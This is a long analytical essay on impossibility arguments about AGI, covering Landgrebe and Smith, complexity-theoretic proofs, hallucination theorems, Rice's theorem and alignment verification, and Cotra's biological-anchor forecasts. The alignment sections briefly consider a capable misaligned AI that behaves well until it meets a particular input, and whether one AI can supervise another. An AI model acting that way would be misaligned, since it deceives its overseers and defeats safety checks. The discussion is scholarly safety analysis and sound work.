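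Critics still make claims of this kind about current methods. Bui (2025) argues in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* that AGI cannot emerge from today's neural networks at any scale. If that is correct, AGI will probably come later than people expect, because someone has to invent another method first. This would lower the probability of an early date, conditional on AGI being possible, without changing the probability that AGI is possible at all.

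### Landgrebe and Smith: no adequate model

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, makes the most explicit denial now in print, and they restated it on 9 October 2026. Both are strict materialists and agree that the brain is a physical system. They describe their position as "a claim about the availability of models" that has nothing to do with the speed of computers.

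They reason that a computer runs algorithms and an algorithm carries out a mathematical model, so no computer can reproduce the behaviour of a system that nobody can model adequately. Mathematics can describe what they call logic systems, whose behaviour follows explicit equations, but it can describe complex systems only partly and for limited purposes. In a complex system, the parts depend on one another, the context keeps changing and the range of possible states isn't fixed. They class the brain and its surroundings as complex systems, and infer that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

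The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example, in which a gambler's money is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a gambler who wins as often as he loses ends each pair of rounds with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what he had, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 20 rounds is about $265, while the typical gambler has about $35. A few very lucky gamblers raise the average, so it is a poor guide to what will happen to any one person.

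Machine learning relies on similar averages. A program adjusts itself to reduce its average error on past examples, and the theory guarantees good results on new examples only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations outside that distribution, so the guarantee never applies.

Losing a guarantee doesn't make failure certain. People have no such guarantee either, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to new situations without preparation. So at least one physical system does this without a complete mathematical model of the world. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten raised the same difficulty about the book, asking why a mathematical limit should stop computers but not people. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that brains don't work by running models. They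 then also need the premise that a computer can cope with novelty only if someone has first obtained an adequate model of something that copes with it. Most of their argument depends on that premise, and the discussion of ergodicity doesn't establish it.

They make three objections to the argument from the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. First, they say the principle is a conjecture. Second, it helps only someone who already has the equations and the starting state. For a brain, this would mean specifying roughly 10^26 interacting particles and everything the brain exchanges with its surroundings, which they write "cannot be obtained". Third, an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce a single course of events and would not predict an open environment.

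The second objection is strong against anyone who hopes to copy a brain particle by particle, and Deutsch's principle doesn't help with the measurements. The third is much weaker, because a person doesn't need to predict the whole environment to act intelligently in it. If a simulated brain received sights and sounds as they happened and responded as the original would, it would be as intelligent as the original.

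Landgrebe and Smith also reject the evidence from benchmarks. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which leading models scored close to 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and finding material flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the published solutions, a sign that the answers had been in the training data. On a newer benchmark that used unpublished code, leading models first scored about 23%.

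Memorised answers inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which makes models look worse than they are. Landgrebe and Smith grant that the newer benchmark was harder by design, so the fall to 23% isn't all due to contamination. They also concede that bad benchmarks are no evidence for their own thesis, because such benchmarks can't show whether an ability is present or absent.

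### Rapaport's two kinds of "cannot"

Rapaport (2024) replied to the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, two years before the restatement. He separates two meanings of "complex systems cannot be modelled". The epistemic "cannot" means that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling them, and the logical "cannot" means that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the logical one, and compare it with Turing's result that no general method can determine whether any given program will stop. But Turing gave a proof, and Rapaport finds none in the book. He finds a long survey of methods that don't work, and the opinions of eminent physicists that mathematics will not undergo the necessary revolution. He replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus.

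Rapaport's other objection is that AGI doesn't need a perfect model. Human drivers have accidents, so a self-driving car is worth having if it has fewer serious ones. People also misread emergencies and miss puns. Every model leaves things out, and a mind that tried to take in everything could not act. AGI only has to perform within the range of human ability, by whatever method. Rapaport likens the book's argument to ruling out a trip to the moon because no ladder is long enough.

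Rapaport shows only that Landgrebe and Smith haven't ruled out an imperfect model being good enough. In some jobs, rare mistakes may do so much harm that an imperfect model would be useless. But Landgrebe and Smith claim that something can never happen, so they need to prove it, and their 2026 restatement doesn't. They write that they do not think the human mind is capable of creating the necessary mathematics, which is a prediction about mathematicians. They also say that their view is compatible with the brain being simulable in principle. On the definitions used here, then, they deny that AGI will ever be feasible, and their argument doesn't refute the existence proof from the brain.

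### A test from mathematics

In the restatement, Landgrebe and Smith predict that, on properly designed tests, machines will be unable to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. An unsolved mathematical problem is a good test of this prediction because there is no published answer to copy.

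De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* reports that OpenAI released hundreds of AI-driven solutions to open questions that same October. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis came six weeks after the restatement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers made sure the code did not prove something easier. They put the standard statement of the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that it matched the theorem proved.

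Contaminated training data can't explain these results. The proofs do combine methods and theorems from the training data, as a defender could point out, and the Riemann proof draws on published results, but human proofs do the same. Landgrebe and Smith's prediction has failed if "absent from their training material" refers to the sequence as a whole. If it refers to sequences unlike anything in the training data, they need to say how unlike, and how well people do with material equally unfamiliar to them. The results also wouldn't test the model if Alpöge supplied every new idea, though that becomes harder to believe as the number of solved problems grows.

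The larger thesis survives, because mathematics is about as far from an open-ended environment as intellectual work can be. The axioms and the question stay fixed while the model works, and a computer can check each step. In Landgrebe and Smith's terms, it is a logic system. A fairer test would have AI systems spend a year running an office or caring for patients, where the people, rules and aims keep changing, and compare them with human staff doing the same work. Success would refute the thesis for that kind of work, while failure would count only against the systems tested.

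### When "cannot" becomes "does not really"

When a machine does something critics had called impossible, some of them say it didn't *really* do it. De Toffoli and Duede propose defining a proof as something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By this definition, the Lean code is not a proof, no matter how many programs check it.

They have a point about understanding. On 22 November Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide to the proof for human readers, but it still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. Mathematicians could be sure that the Riemann hypothesis was true well before they could understand why. But the definition makes "AI has proved it" depend on the readers as well as the machine. If mathematicians come to understand the argument next year, it will become a proof without any change in what AI did.

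People who claim that machines can't do some task are retreating if, once a machine does it, they claim only that the machine lacks something no performance could reveal. Searle never retreated in this sense, because his claim was about understanding from the start. Nothing a machine does can refute the new claim, but the claim no longer helps anyone predict what machines will do. Someone who says that machines don't really prove theorems, drive or diagnose illness has given no reason to think that mathematicians, drivers or doctors will keep their work, or that the machines will be harmless.

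Critics can also move to a new claim about performance. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher who said, within a week of the announcement, that AI lacks genuine creativity because no AI has come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. Almost no human mathematician meets the new standard, so it can't distinguish people from machines. Unlike the redefinition of proof, though, this claim is one that a machine could prove wrong. Testing it would be slow, because a question earns that rank only after mathematicians have worked on it for decades.

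## What do impossibility theorems about AI rule out?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that mathematics rules out AGI, but they give no proof. Other critics of AI offer proofs about learning human behaviour, giving false answers, carrying out long computations, and checking whether a program is safe. Each theorem covers a very large class of problems, questions or programs, while the headlines drawn from it are about the AI systems that people use or hope to build.

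Some of these proofs come from complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, n. A problem is tractable if some method solves every instance in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². If the number grows like 2^n, it soon becomes impractically large. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2^n is about 10^30, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years. Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Nearly all of them believe that no such method exists, although nobody has proved it.

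A worst-case result proves that a problem has some hard instances, but leaves open how common they are. For example, it is NP-hard to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by choosing which of its variables are true and which are false. But if the formula is a list of conditions that each link only two variables, a computer can solve it quickly even when the list is long. So a proof that a problem is NP-hard doesn't show that a particular instance of it is hard.

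### Learning to behave like a person

The most ambitious of these results is the Ingenia theorem, named after an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia. It comes from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024). They assume that human thought is a form of computation, so they accept that a human-like machine is possible in principle, but they deny that anyone can build one in practice. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor: "Flying pigs are also possible in principle".

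Dr. Ingenia, an engineer, wants a program that behaves like people, and works under ideal conditions. The engineer can draw example after error-free example, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Any learning method is allowed, including ones nobody has invented yet. The only limit on the finished program is that it must fit in a given amount of memory.

The standard for success is very low. If 4 of 16 possible responses to a situation would be human-like, a program that chose at random would succeed 25% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program has to beat chance by at least 1/n^d, where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation and d is some fixed number. The learning method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast as n grows. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no tractable method can meet even this standard.

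The proof shows that a fast learning method would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be intractable. The input is a set of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard.

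If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, test the resulting program on new strings, and repeat this several times. If the best program beat chance, a good predictor would have to exist, and if none did, we could be almost certain that there was no such predictor. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as is usually assumed, the method cannot exist.

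Van Rooij and colleagues say they have formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They extend the argument to single abilities such as language and perception, because each must also cope with an unlimited range of situations. The Dutch-language technology magazine Computable wrote that there would never be enough computing power to create AGI by machine learning.

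The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the theorem and this conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with examples from human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any source that a fast program could imitate. The proof therefore rules out only methods that can learn from every such source. A method that learned human behaviour well might be useless on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case there would be no contradiction. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions are easy to compute but too hard to learn from examples.

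Guerzhoy shows the problem by changing the subject of the theorem. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs, the rest of the proof stays the same. The proof would then show that no tractable method can learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks have done since 2012. A similar substitution would show that computers can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones. An argument that rules out such an easy task must be wrong, and the fault is that it never uses any fact about people, photographs or brightness.

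Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. A learning method can exploit such structure through its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a bias that suited natural images. Nobody knows whether people can find a suitable bias for general intelligence, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that they can.

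Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that the source of the examples isn't completely arbitrary, because a fast program must be able to produce them. This condition is reasonable if the brain is a fast computer. But Guerzhoy points out that it also allows sources unlike anything people do, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to look random. Another reply is that people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, so human behaviour must include some hard-to-learn sources. For example, someone could encrypt messages with a secret random key. Neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict the coded text without the key, so an AI could fail at this and still be fully human-like.

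Guerzhoy's paper appeared in 2026 in the journal that had published the theorem. In their later review, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest repeat the theorem and write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". They do not address Guerzhoy's objection.

Van Rooij and colleagues are more convincing when they argue against the claim that AGI is inevitable. They say this claim requires a tractable procedure that is guaranteed to find AGI, and nobody has one. But people often find things without a guarantee. Deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most a given length is also NP-hard, yet Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. A forecaster can likewise give AGI an even chance by 2050 without claiming to have a procedure that always works.

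The reply also shows that a forecaster can be certain the Ingenia proof is correct and still not change a forecast, because the proof doesn't cover a machine that learns human behaviour and little else.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

A language model hallucinates when it gives a false answer that sounds plausible. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) sets out to prove that no improvement in design, training or data can eliminate this. The paper treats a model as a program that turns each question into an answer, and assumes that each question has exactly one correct answer. By its definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

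Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We list all the models in one column, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and all the questions along the top. We then invent a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on down the diagonal. Here the answers are numbers, and each correct answer is one more than the number on the diagonal:

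| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 9 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 7 | **1** | 5 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 9 | **8** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 2 | 9 |

Every model on the list now gets at least one question wrong, however long the list is. The result is stronger if the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that point on the list. Model 50 is then wrong about question 50 and every later question, and each model makes infinitely many mistakes. The theorem applies to all current language models because they belong to a class that a program can list.

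Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable for real models because their formal world is part of the real one. But in their proof, they define the correct answers to contradict the models' answers. This doesn't show that models must be wrong about medicine, history or any other subject people ask about. We could use the same method to define "correct" answers that contradict every answer a particular doctor will ever give, and this would be no reason to distrust the doctor.

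The definition of hallucination is also stricter than the ordinary one. It allows only one correct output for each question, so a model that outputs "I don't know" counts as hallucinating unless that is the correct answer. In practice, a model that gave this reply whenever it was uncertain would avoid most of the problem that worries its users.

A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely make a mistake. Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. If a model is right about the first 30 questions and wrong about all the others, the chance that a user asks one it gets wrong is 1/2^30, or about one in a billion. At one question a second, the model would make a mistake about once every 34 years.

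In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that there is a truth about which every model makes infinitely many mistakes. But they prove that the probability of a mistake can be brought as close to zero as anyone likes, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long the questions will be. They compare this with Claude Shannon's theorem about sending messages over noisy channels. Engineers who rely on that theorem accept a tiny probability of error, and communications work well enough.

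So if a real model often hallucinates, the cause must lie in its data or its algorithm, and diagonalisation doesn't explain it. This seems right, but the result of Suzuki and colleagues is also only about what is possible in principle. They assume nothing about the structure of language, and without such an assumption "enough" data could be far more than anyone could collect. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible texts of just 20 tokens. The guarantee also depends on users asking the kinds of question that the training data represents, and an attacker will look for other kinds.

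A user deciding whether to trust a model needs to know how often it is wrong, and neither theorem gives that rate for any real model. Xu and colleagues mention a result by Kalai and Vempala that comes closer, because it sets a minimum hallucination rate for models whose probabilities are well calibrated.

### Computation in a single step

A language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token it produces. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues from this that there are tasks no such model can do. Most language models use a design called the transformer, which needs roughly N² × d operations to process an input of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The number of operations doesn't depend on the difficulty of the question. One small model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the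 prompt asked for an explanation of renewable energy or the solution to an equation.

A model limited to this many operations cannot complete a task that needs more. Sikka and Sikka support this with the time-hierarchy theorem of 1965, in which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers given more time can solve some problems they otherwise could not. Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a task takes n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than the length of the prompt, a model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They extend this to agents, systems that use a model to carry out a task over many steps, for example by searching the web or running programs.

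One of their examples doesn't fit the theorem. The usual way to multiply two square tables of numbers with n rows each takes about n³ steps. A prompt that contains both tables must be at least 2n² tokens long, so by their formula the model performs at least 4n⁴ × d operations on it, which is more than n³. A model may still multiply the tables wrongly, but not because it performs too few operations.

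The more serious problem is that the limit applies to a single step, and models take many. A model runs once for each token it produces, and each run can use what the model has already written. The small model performs about 6.4 billion operations per token. If it writes 10,000 tokens of working at that rate, it performs about 64 trillion more operations, almost 600 times as many as it used to read the question. People get past the limits of a single step in the same way, which is why most of us can multiply two six-digit numbers on paper but few can do it in our heads.

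Sikka and Sikka say that intuitively they don't believe "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, overcome the limit. One of their reasons is that the computation in each step is still limited, which is true but doesn't limit the total computation. The other is that models can't write enough tokens for the hardest tasks. This is a real restriction, but it depends on the price of tokens and how long people will wait, so it can change from year to year, unlike a theorem.

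In experiments by researchers at Apple, reasoning models failed on large versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Most people would also fail to write them all out, but a program a few lines long can print them. An agent that can write and run such a program doesn't need to do the computation inside the model. It can also hand a formal proof to a separate proof-checker, so the language model doesn't have to check every line itself.

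Sikka and Sikka argue that agents can't reliably check one another's work either. Their example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes, and they say an agent would have to compare a claimed shortest route with all the others to verify it. But they reach this conclusion by ruling out shortcuts such as bounds and rules of thumb. Programs that use bounds can prove that a route is the shortest without examining every alternative, and have done so for tens of thousands of cities. A delivery company would also usually accept a route 1% longer than the shortest.

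They concede that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities" than one, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion about agents. If two models can do more by passing work between them, one model can do more by running twice and reading its own notes, which is how an agent works.

These theorems are still useful as a warning about single steps. A model that has to do a long calculation in one step, with no working and no tools, can only guess or recall the result. We have to measure agents' performance to find out which tasks they fail at when they have time and tools.

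### A checker for every program

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem doesn't cover facts about how a program is written, such as its length, which a computer can check easily.

The proof relies on Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose we had a checker that could always determine whether a program would do something unsafe. We could take any program P and write a new one that runs P in isolation and then, if P stops, does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly when P stops, so running the checker on it would show whether P stops. No program can do that for every P, so the checker cannot exist.

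*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to alignment, which means getting an AI to do reliably what people intend. The theorem applies because alignment is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others don't. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that any algorithm for certifying the safety of highly capable AIs will sometimes approve an unsafe system, miss a safe one or take too long. He thinks better engineering won't change this.

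Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that gives the right answer for every program. It doesn't rule out correct answers for a particular program or a large class of programs, or a checker that sometimes returns "unknown". Programmers routinely use checkers of this last kind. Many programming languages reject any program that the checker can't show to be free of certain errors, including some programs that would have worked. The programmer then rewrites those in a form that the computer can check.

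Developers of AI could do the same and build only systems they know how to check. Gumbau Mezquita describes a proposal of this kind by Melo and colleagues (2025), who want to restrict AI to designs guaranteed to stop. He grants that a single, fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, though doing so may be impractical. His main reply is that a general intelligence would rewrite itself and could become any of infinitely many finite systems, and that no algorithm can certify in advance that every such system will stay safe after its next change.

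This applies "every" to changes instead of programs. We could let a system adopt only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita discusses several such restrictions and says that each sacrifices the system's freedom to change, the speed of checking or the exactness of the guarantee. He is right, but the size of the sacrifice doesn't follow from Rice's theorem. A system that had to reject many harmless improvements might still be very capable.

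He also argues that one AI can't supervise another, because any supervisor able to audit a general intelligence would itself be a general intelligence and need its own supervisor. This doesn't follow if the supervised system has to supply a proof, because checking a proof takes far less ability than finding one. In 2005 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier used the program Coq to check a proof of the four-colour theorem, which is about colouring maps. Coq could not have found that proof by itself, and it doesn't need a superhuman mathematician to supervise it.

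There are still good reasons to doubt that anyone will soon prove an advanced AI safe. A proof needs a mathematical definition of "what people intend", and nobody has one. Modern systems also consist of billions of learned numbers that no one arranged to be easy to check. These obstacles may be as serious as Gumbau Mezquita thinks, but they are practical obstacles, and his theorem does not depend on either of them.

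### Four tests

The same few mistakes recur when people apply these theorems to real systems, and four questions will catch most of them:

1. Does the theorem concern the worst case or the typical case?
2. Does it rule out only perfect success, or also success that is good enough?
3. Which systems does it cover, and are they the ones in the headline?
4. Would the same argument condemn people, or machines that already work?

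An impossibility theorem can be strong in one respect and weak in another. The Ingenia theorem rules out even a slight improvement on chance, but it is a worst-case result about all possible sources of data. Sikka and Sikka's argument fails mainly because it applies a limit on a single step to agents that take thousands of steps.

The fourth question is often the quickest to answer because it requires no mathematics. Children learn to behave like people partly by observing people. If the Ingenia theorem showed that nothing could learn human behaviour from examples, it would show that children can't either. A defender of the theorem who replies that evolution has prepared children's brains for the task must then explain why engineers can't give a machine a similar start.

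In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) asks how brains capable of human-level language arose. If the Earth is a physical system and no physical process can produce human-level language in a reasonable number of steps, then either NP-hard problems have fast solutions or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. Someone could accept the accident, since people could only discuss it on a planet where it had happened. Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt that NP-hard problems are intractable, a view that is unpopular among computer scientists but held by some. Anyone who dislikes both options can instead reject the claim that producing human-level language is intractable. He also finds that many well-known arguments against language models are claims about what they can learn from a feasible amount of data, and that none of these claims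 is close to being proved.

### The same theorems on both sides

Sceptics use impossibility theorems to argue that AI will never become very capable, while people who fear very capable AI use them to argue that nobody can make it safe. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) gives five mathematical arguments that machine learning can't produce a system that is both safe and highly capable. Yao says that society must limit the power of AI, accept a risk that verification can't remove, or find a completely new approach.

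Yao's argument begins with what he calls a paradox. We use machine learning because we can't list all the rules for a task. To make a system safe, we would have to give it examples that cover every safety rule, which would require the list we don't have. This reasoning fails the fourth test. Nobody can list the rules for recognising a face or writing a good sentence, yet machines have learned to do both from incomplete examples. People also learn to drive safely without seeing every kind of accident.

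He also argues that safe systems make up none of the volume of the space of possible systems, so finding one is like trying to hit "an infinitely thin target". This would matter if developers chose systems at random. A dart thrown at random at a number line would have no chance of landing exactly on a whole number, but anyone who wants a whole number can write one down. How easily training can find a safe system depends on how well developers can aim, which the size of the target doesn't determine.

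Yao also argues that verifying safety belongs to a class of problems believed to be intractable. He explicitly assumes that a system counts as safe only if someone has proved that it will cause no catastrophe on any input. He acknowledges that engineers have verified hardware and software for decades, though the number of cases to check grows very quickly with the size of the system.

The assumption about inputs is more reasonable for safety than for capability. A translator that fails on one sentence in a million is excellent. But if one input in a million makes a system help build a weapon, someone may search for that input, and a capable misaligned system could behave well until it received it. In that case, a low average error rate gives little assurance of safety, and the result of Suzuki and colleagues offers no protection.

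The worst input to a particular system matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to release it, but the worst of all possible programs matters only if someone intends to build it. Rice's theorem and the usual hardness results for verification concern the worst program, because they show that no general method of checking works for every program. They don't show that checking would fail on the program a company plans to release, and the company can choose its design partly to avoid that failure.

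The theorems do rule out some promises. If the usual assumption about NP-hard problems is correct, no learning method can learn everything that a fast program can produce. No model can answer every question correctly whatever the truth happens to be, and no fixed amount of computation is enough for every task. It is also impossible to build a tool that can certify any AI system with no errors and no refusals.

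## Can the existence of the human brain be turned into a date?

The human brain shows that the laws of nature allow general intelligence. To conclude that people will build it, we also have to assume that they keep trying, that they can find a design that works, that somebody can pay for it, and that no war, law or change of mind stops them. To conclude that they will build it by 2050, we also need to know how fast they will progress. Philosophers have worked out careful arguments from "possible" to "will happen", while most attempts at a date have come from people who measure the brain.

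### If research never stops

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a very general bridging premise, the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". By "possible" he means consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

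The conjecture is about capabilities rather than particular machines. The ladder to the moon is therefore not a counterexample, because rockets provide the same capability. Bostrom expects even neglected capabilities to arrive eventually, because general advances will make them achievable with very little effort.

He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be so difficult that people would never manage to develop it, as Landgrebe and Smith believe about AGI. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continues, perhaps because of a permanent worldwide ban.

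If the conjecture is true, AGI is possible, and research never stops, the forecast curve F(t) eventually rises to 1, but it could get there by 2035 or by the year 12,000. The conjecture sets no deadline, so no wait, however long, could refute it. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it.

### "Absent defeaters"

The philosopher David Chalmers makes a more specific argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "emulate" to mean simulating the brain closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. In outline:

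1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate it.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Defeaters are things that stop intelligent beings from using a capacity they have. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He keeps the definition narrow because if anything could count as a defeater, the conclusion would be nearly trivial, since everything happens unless something prevents it. But he admits that the boundary is blurry and that limited resources might or might not count. This matters a great deal to forecasters because, if high cost counts as a defeater, the argument could be sound even if nobody could ever afford to emulate a brain.

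The timing comes entirely from "before long" in the second premise, which Chalmers stipulates to mean "within centuries". He supports the premise by pointing out that physical processes can be simulated as closely as we like and that our understanding of biological machines keeps improving, but neither point shows how soon AI will arrive.

Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He thought the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. This was a judgement about the state of research in 2010, and someone could have accepted every step of his argument without sharing that judgement. He cites the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI by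 2030. Both thought such machines were possible, but their dates were 30 years apart.

### Counting the brain's operations

To calculate a date, we need a quantity that we can measure in the brain and whose growth we can measure in computers. The usual choice is computation, counted in operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computation the brain does. One of his methods counts signals between nerve cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections that carry these signals, and each carries 0.1 to 2 signals a second. If imitating one signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the brain does the equivalent of roughly 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities,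 given the right software. He warned that the software might be very hard to create, so even a perfect count would not remove Chalmers's bottleneck.

### From one lifetime to all of evolution

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy also asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, is the most serious attempt so far to get a date from biology. "TAI" is transformative AI, which would raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and then when somebody could afford that much.

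She based the estimates on several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The smallest is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to 10^24 operations.

The largest is the computation done by every nervous system in our evolutionary history. The first nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds ago. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, performing 10^4 operations a second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they performed 10^25 operations a second, or 10^41 operations over the whole period.

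She was sceptical of both. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes, and it was far from transformative. Babies may also be born with knowledge that a machine would have to learn. And if 10^24 operations were nearly enough, a rich company could already have trained a transformative system, yet none had. So even assuming that a lifetime was the right anchor, she set the median requirement about 1,000 times higher, at 10^27, and called this choice somewhat arbitrary. The evolution anchor assumes that engineers can do little better than rerun natural selection from a primitive starting point.

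Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these extremes, which assume that a transformative system would be a scaled-up version of the neural networks of 2020. It would perform about 10^16 operations for each second of experience, ten times her figure for the brain. She calculated the training requirement as

training operations = F × H × N

F is the number of operations per second of experience. H is the "horizon", roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to find out whether the system is doing well. N is the number of these trials the system needs, which grows with the size of the network. A system that learns by predicting the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one learning to manage a long project might need years of experience for each trial. Cotra thought H could plausibly be anything from one second to several years, and called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

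| Anchor | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^15 a second for 10^9 seconds | 10^24 |
| Neural network, short horizon | F × H × N, with H as short as a second | about 10^31 |
| Neural network, long horizon | F × H × N, with H as long as several years | about 10^38 |
| All of evolution | 10^25 a second for 10^16 seconds | 10^41 |

The two middle rows use the same estimate of the brain but differ by a factor of ten million because of an assumption about how machines learn.

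### From operations to years

Cotra then assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better methods would halve the amount needed every two or three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. She set a ceiling on each trend. Her median date for transformative AI becoming affordable was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

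In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, for reasons unrelated to her estimate of the brain. One was that she now thought an AI that could automate AI research would be transformative enough, and another was that training with short horizons seemed more likely to work.

If the available computation multiplies by g each year, it grows tenfold every 1/log10(g) years. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 factors of ten apart, so at fivefold annual growth, getting from one to the other takes 17/0.70, or about 24 years.

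Fivefold annual growth in training compute is close to the recent trend. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) takes its headline figure from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. Doubling every five months is 5.3-fold growth a year.

Efficiency is harder to measure. The research group Epoch AI compares models' scores with the computation used to train them to estimate how much of the improvement is due to more computation and how much to better software. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, so each year developers need only a sixth as much computation to reach the same level of ability. If the computation used also grows fivefold a year, effective computation grows thirtyfold a year, and the 17 factors of ten take 11.5 years.

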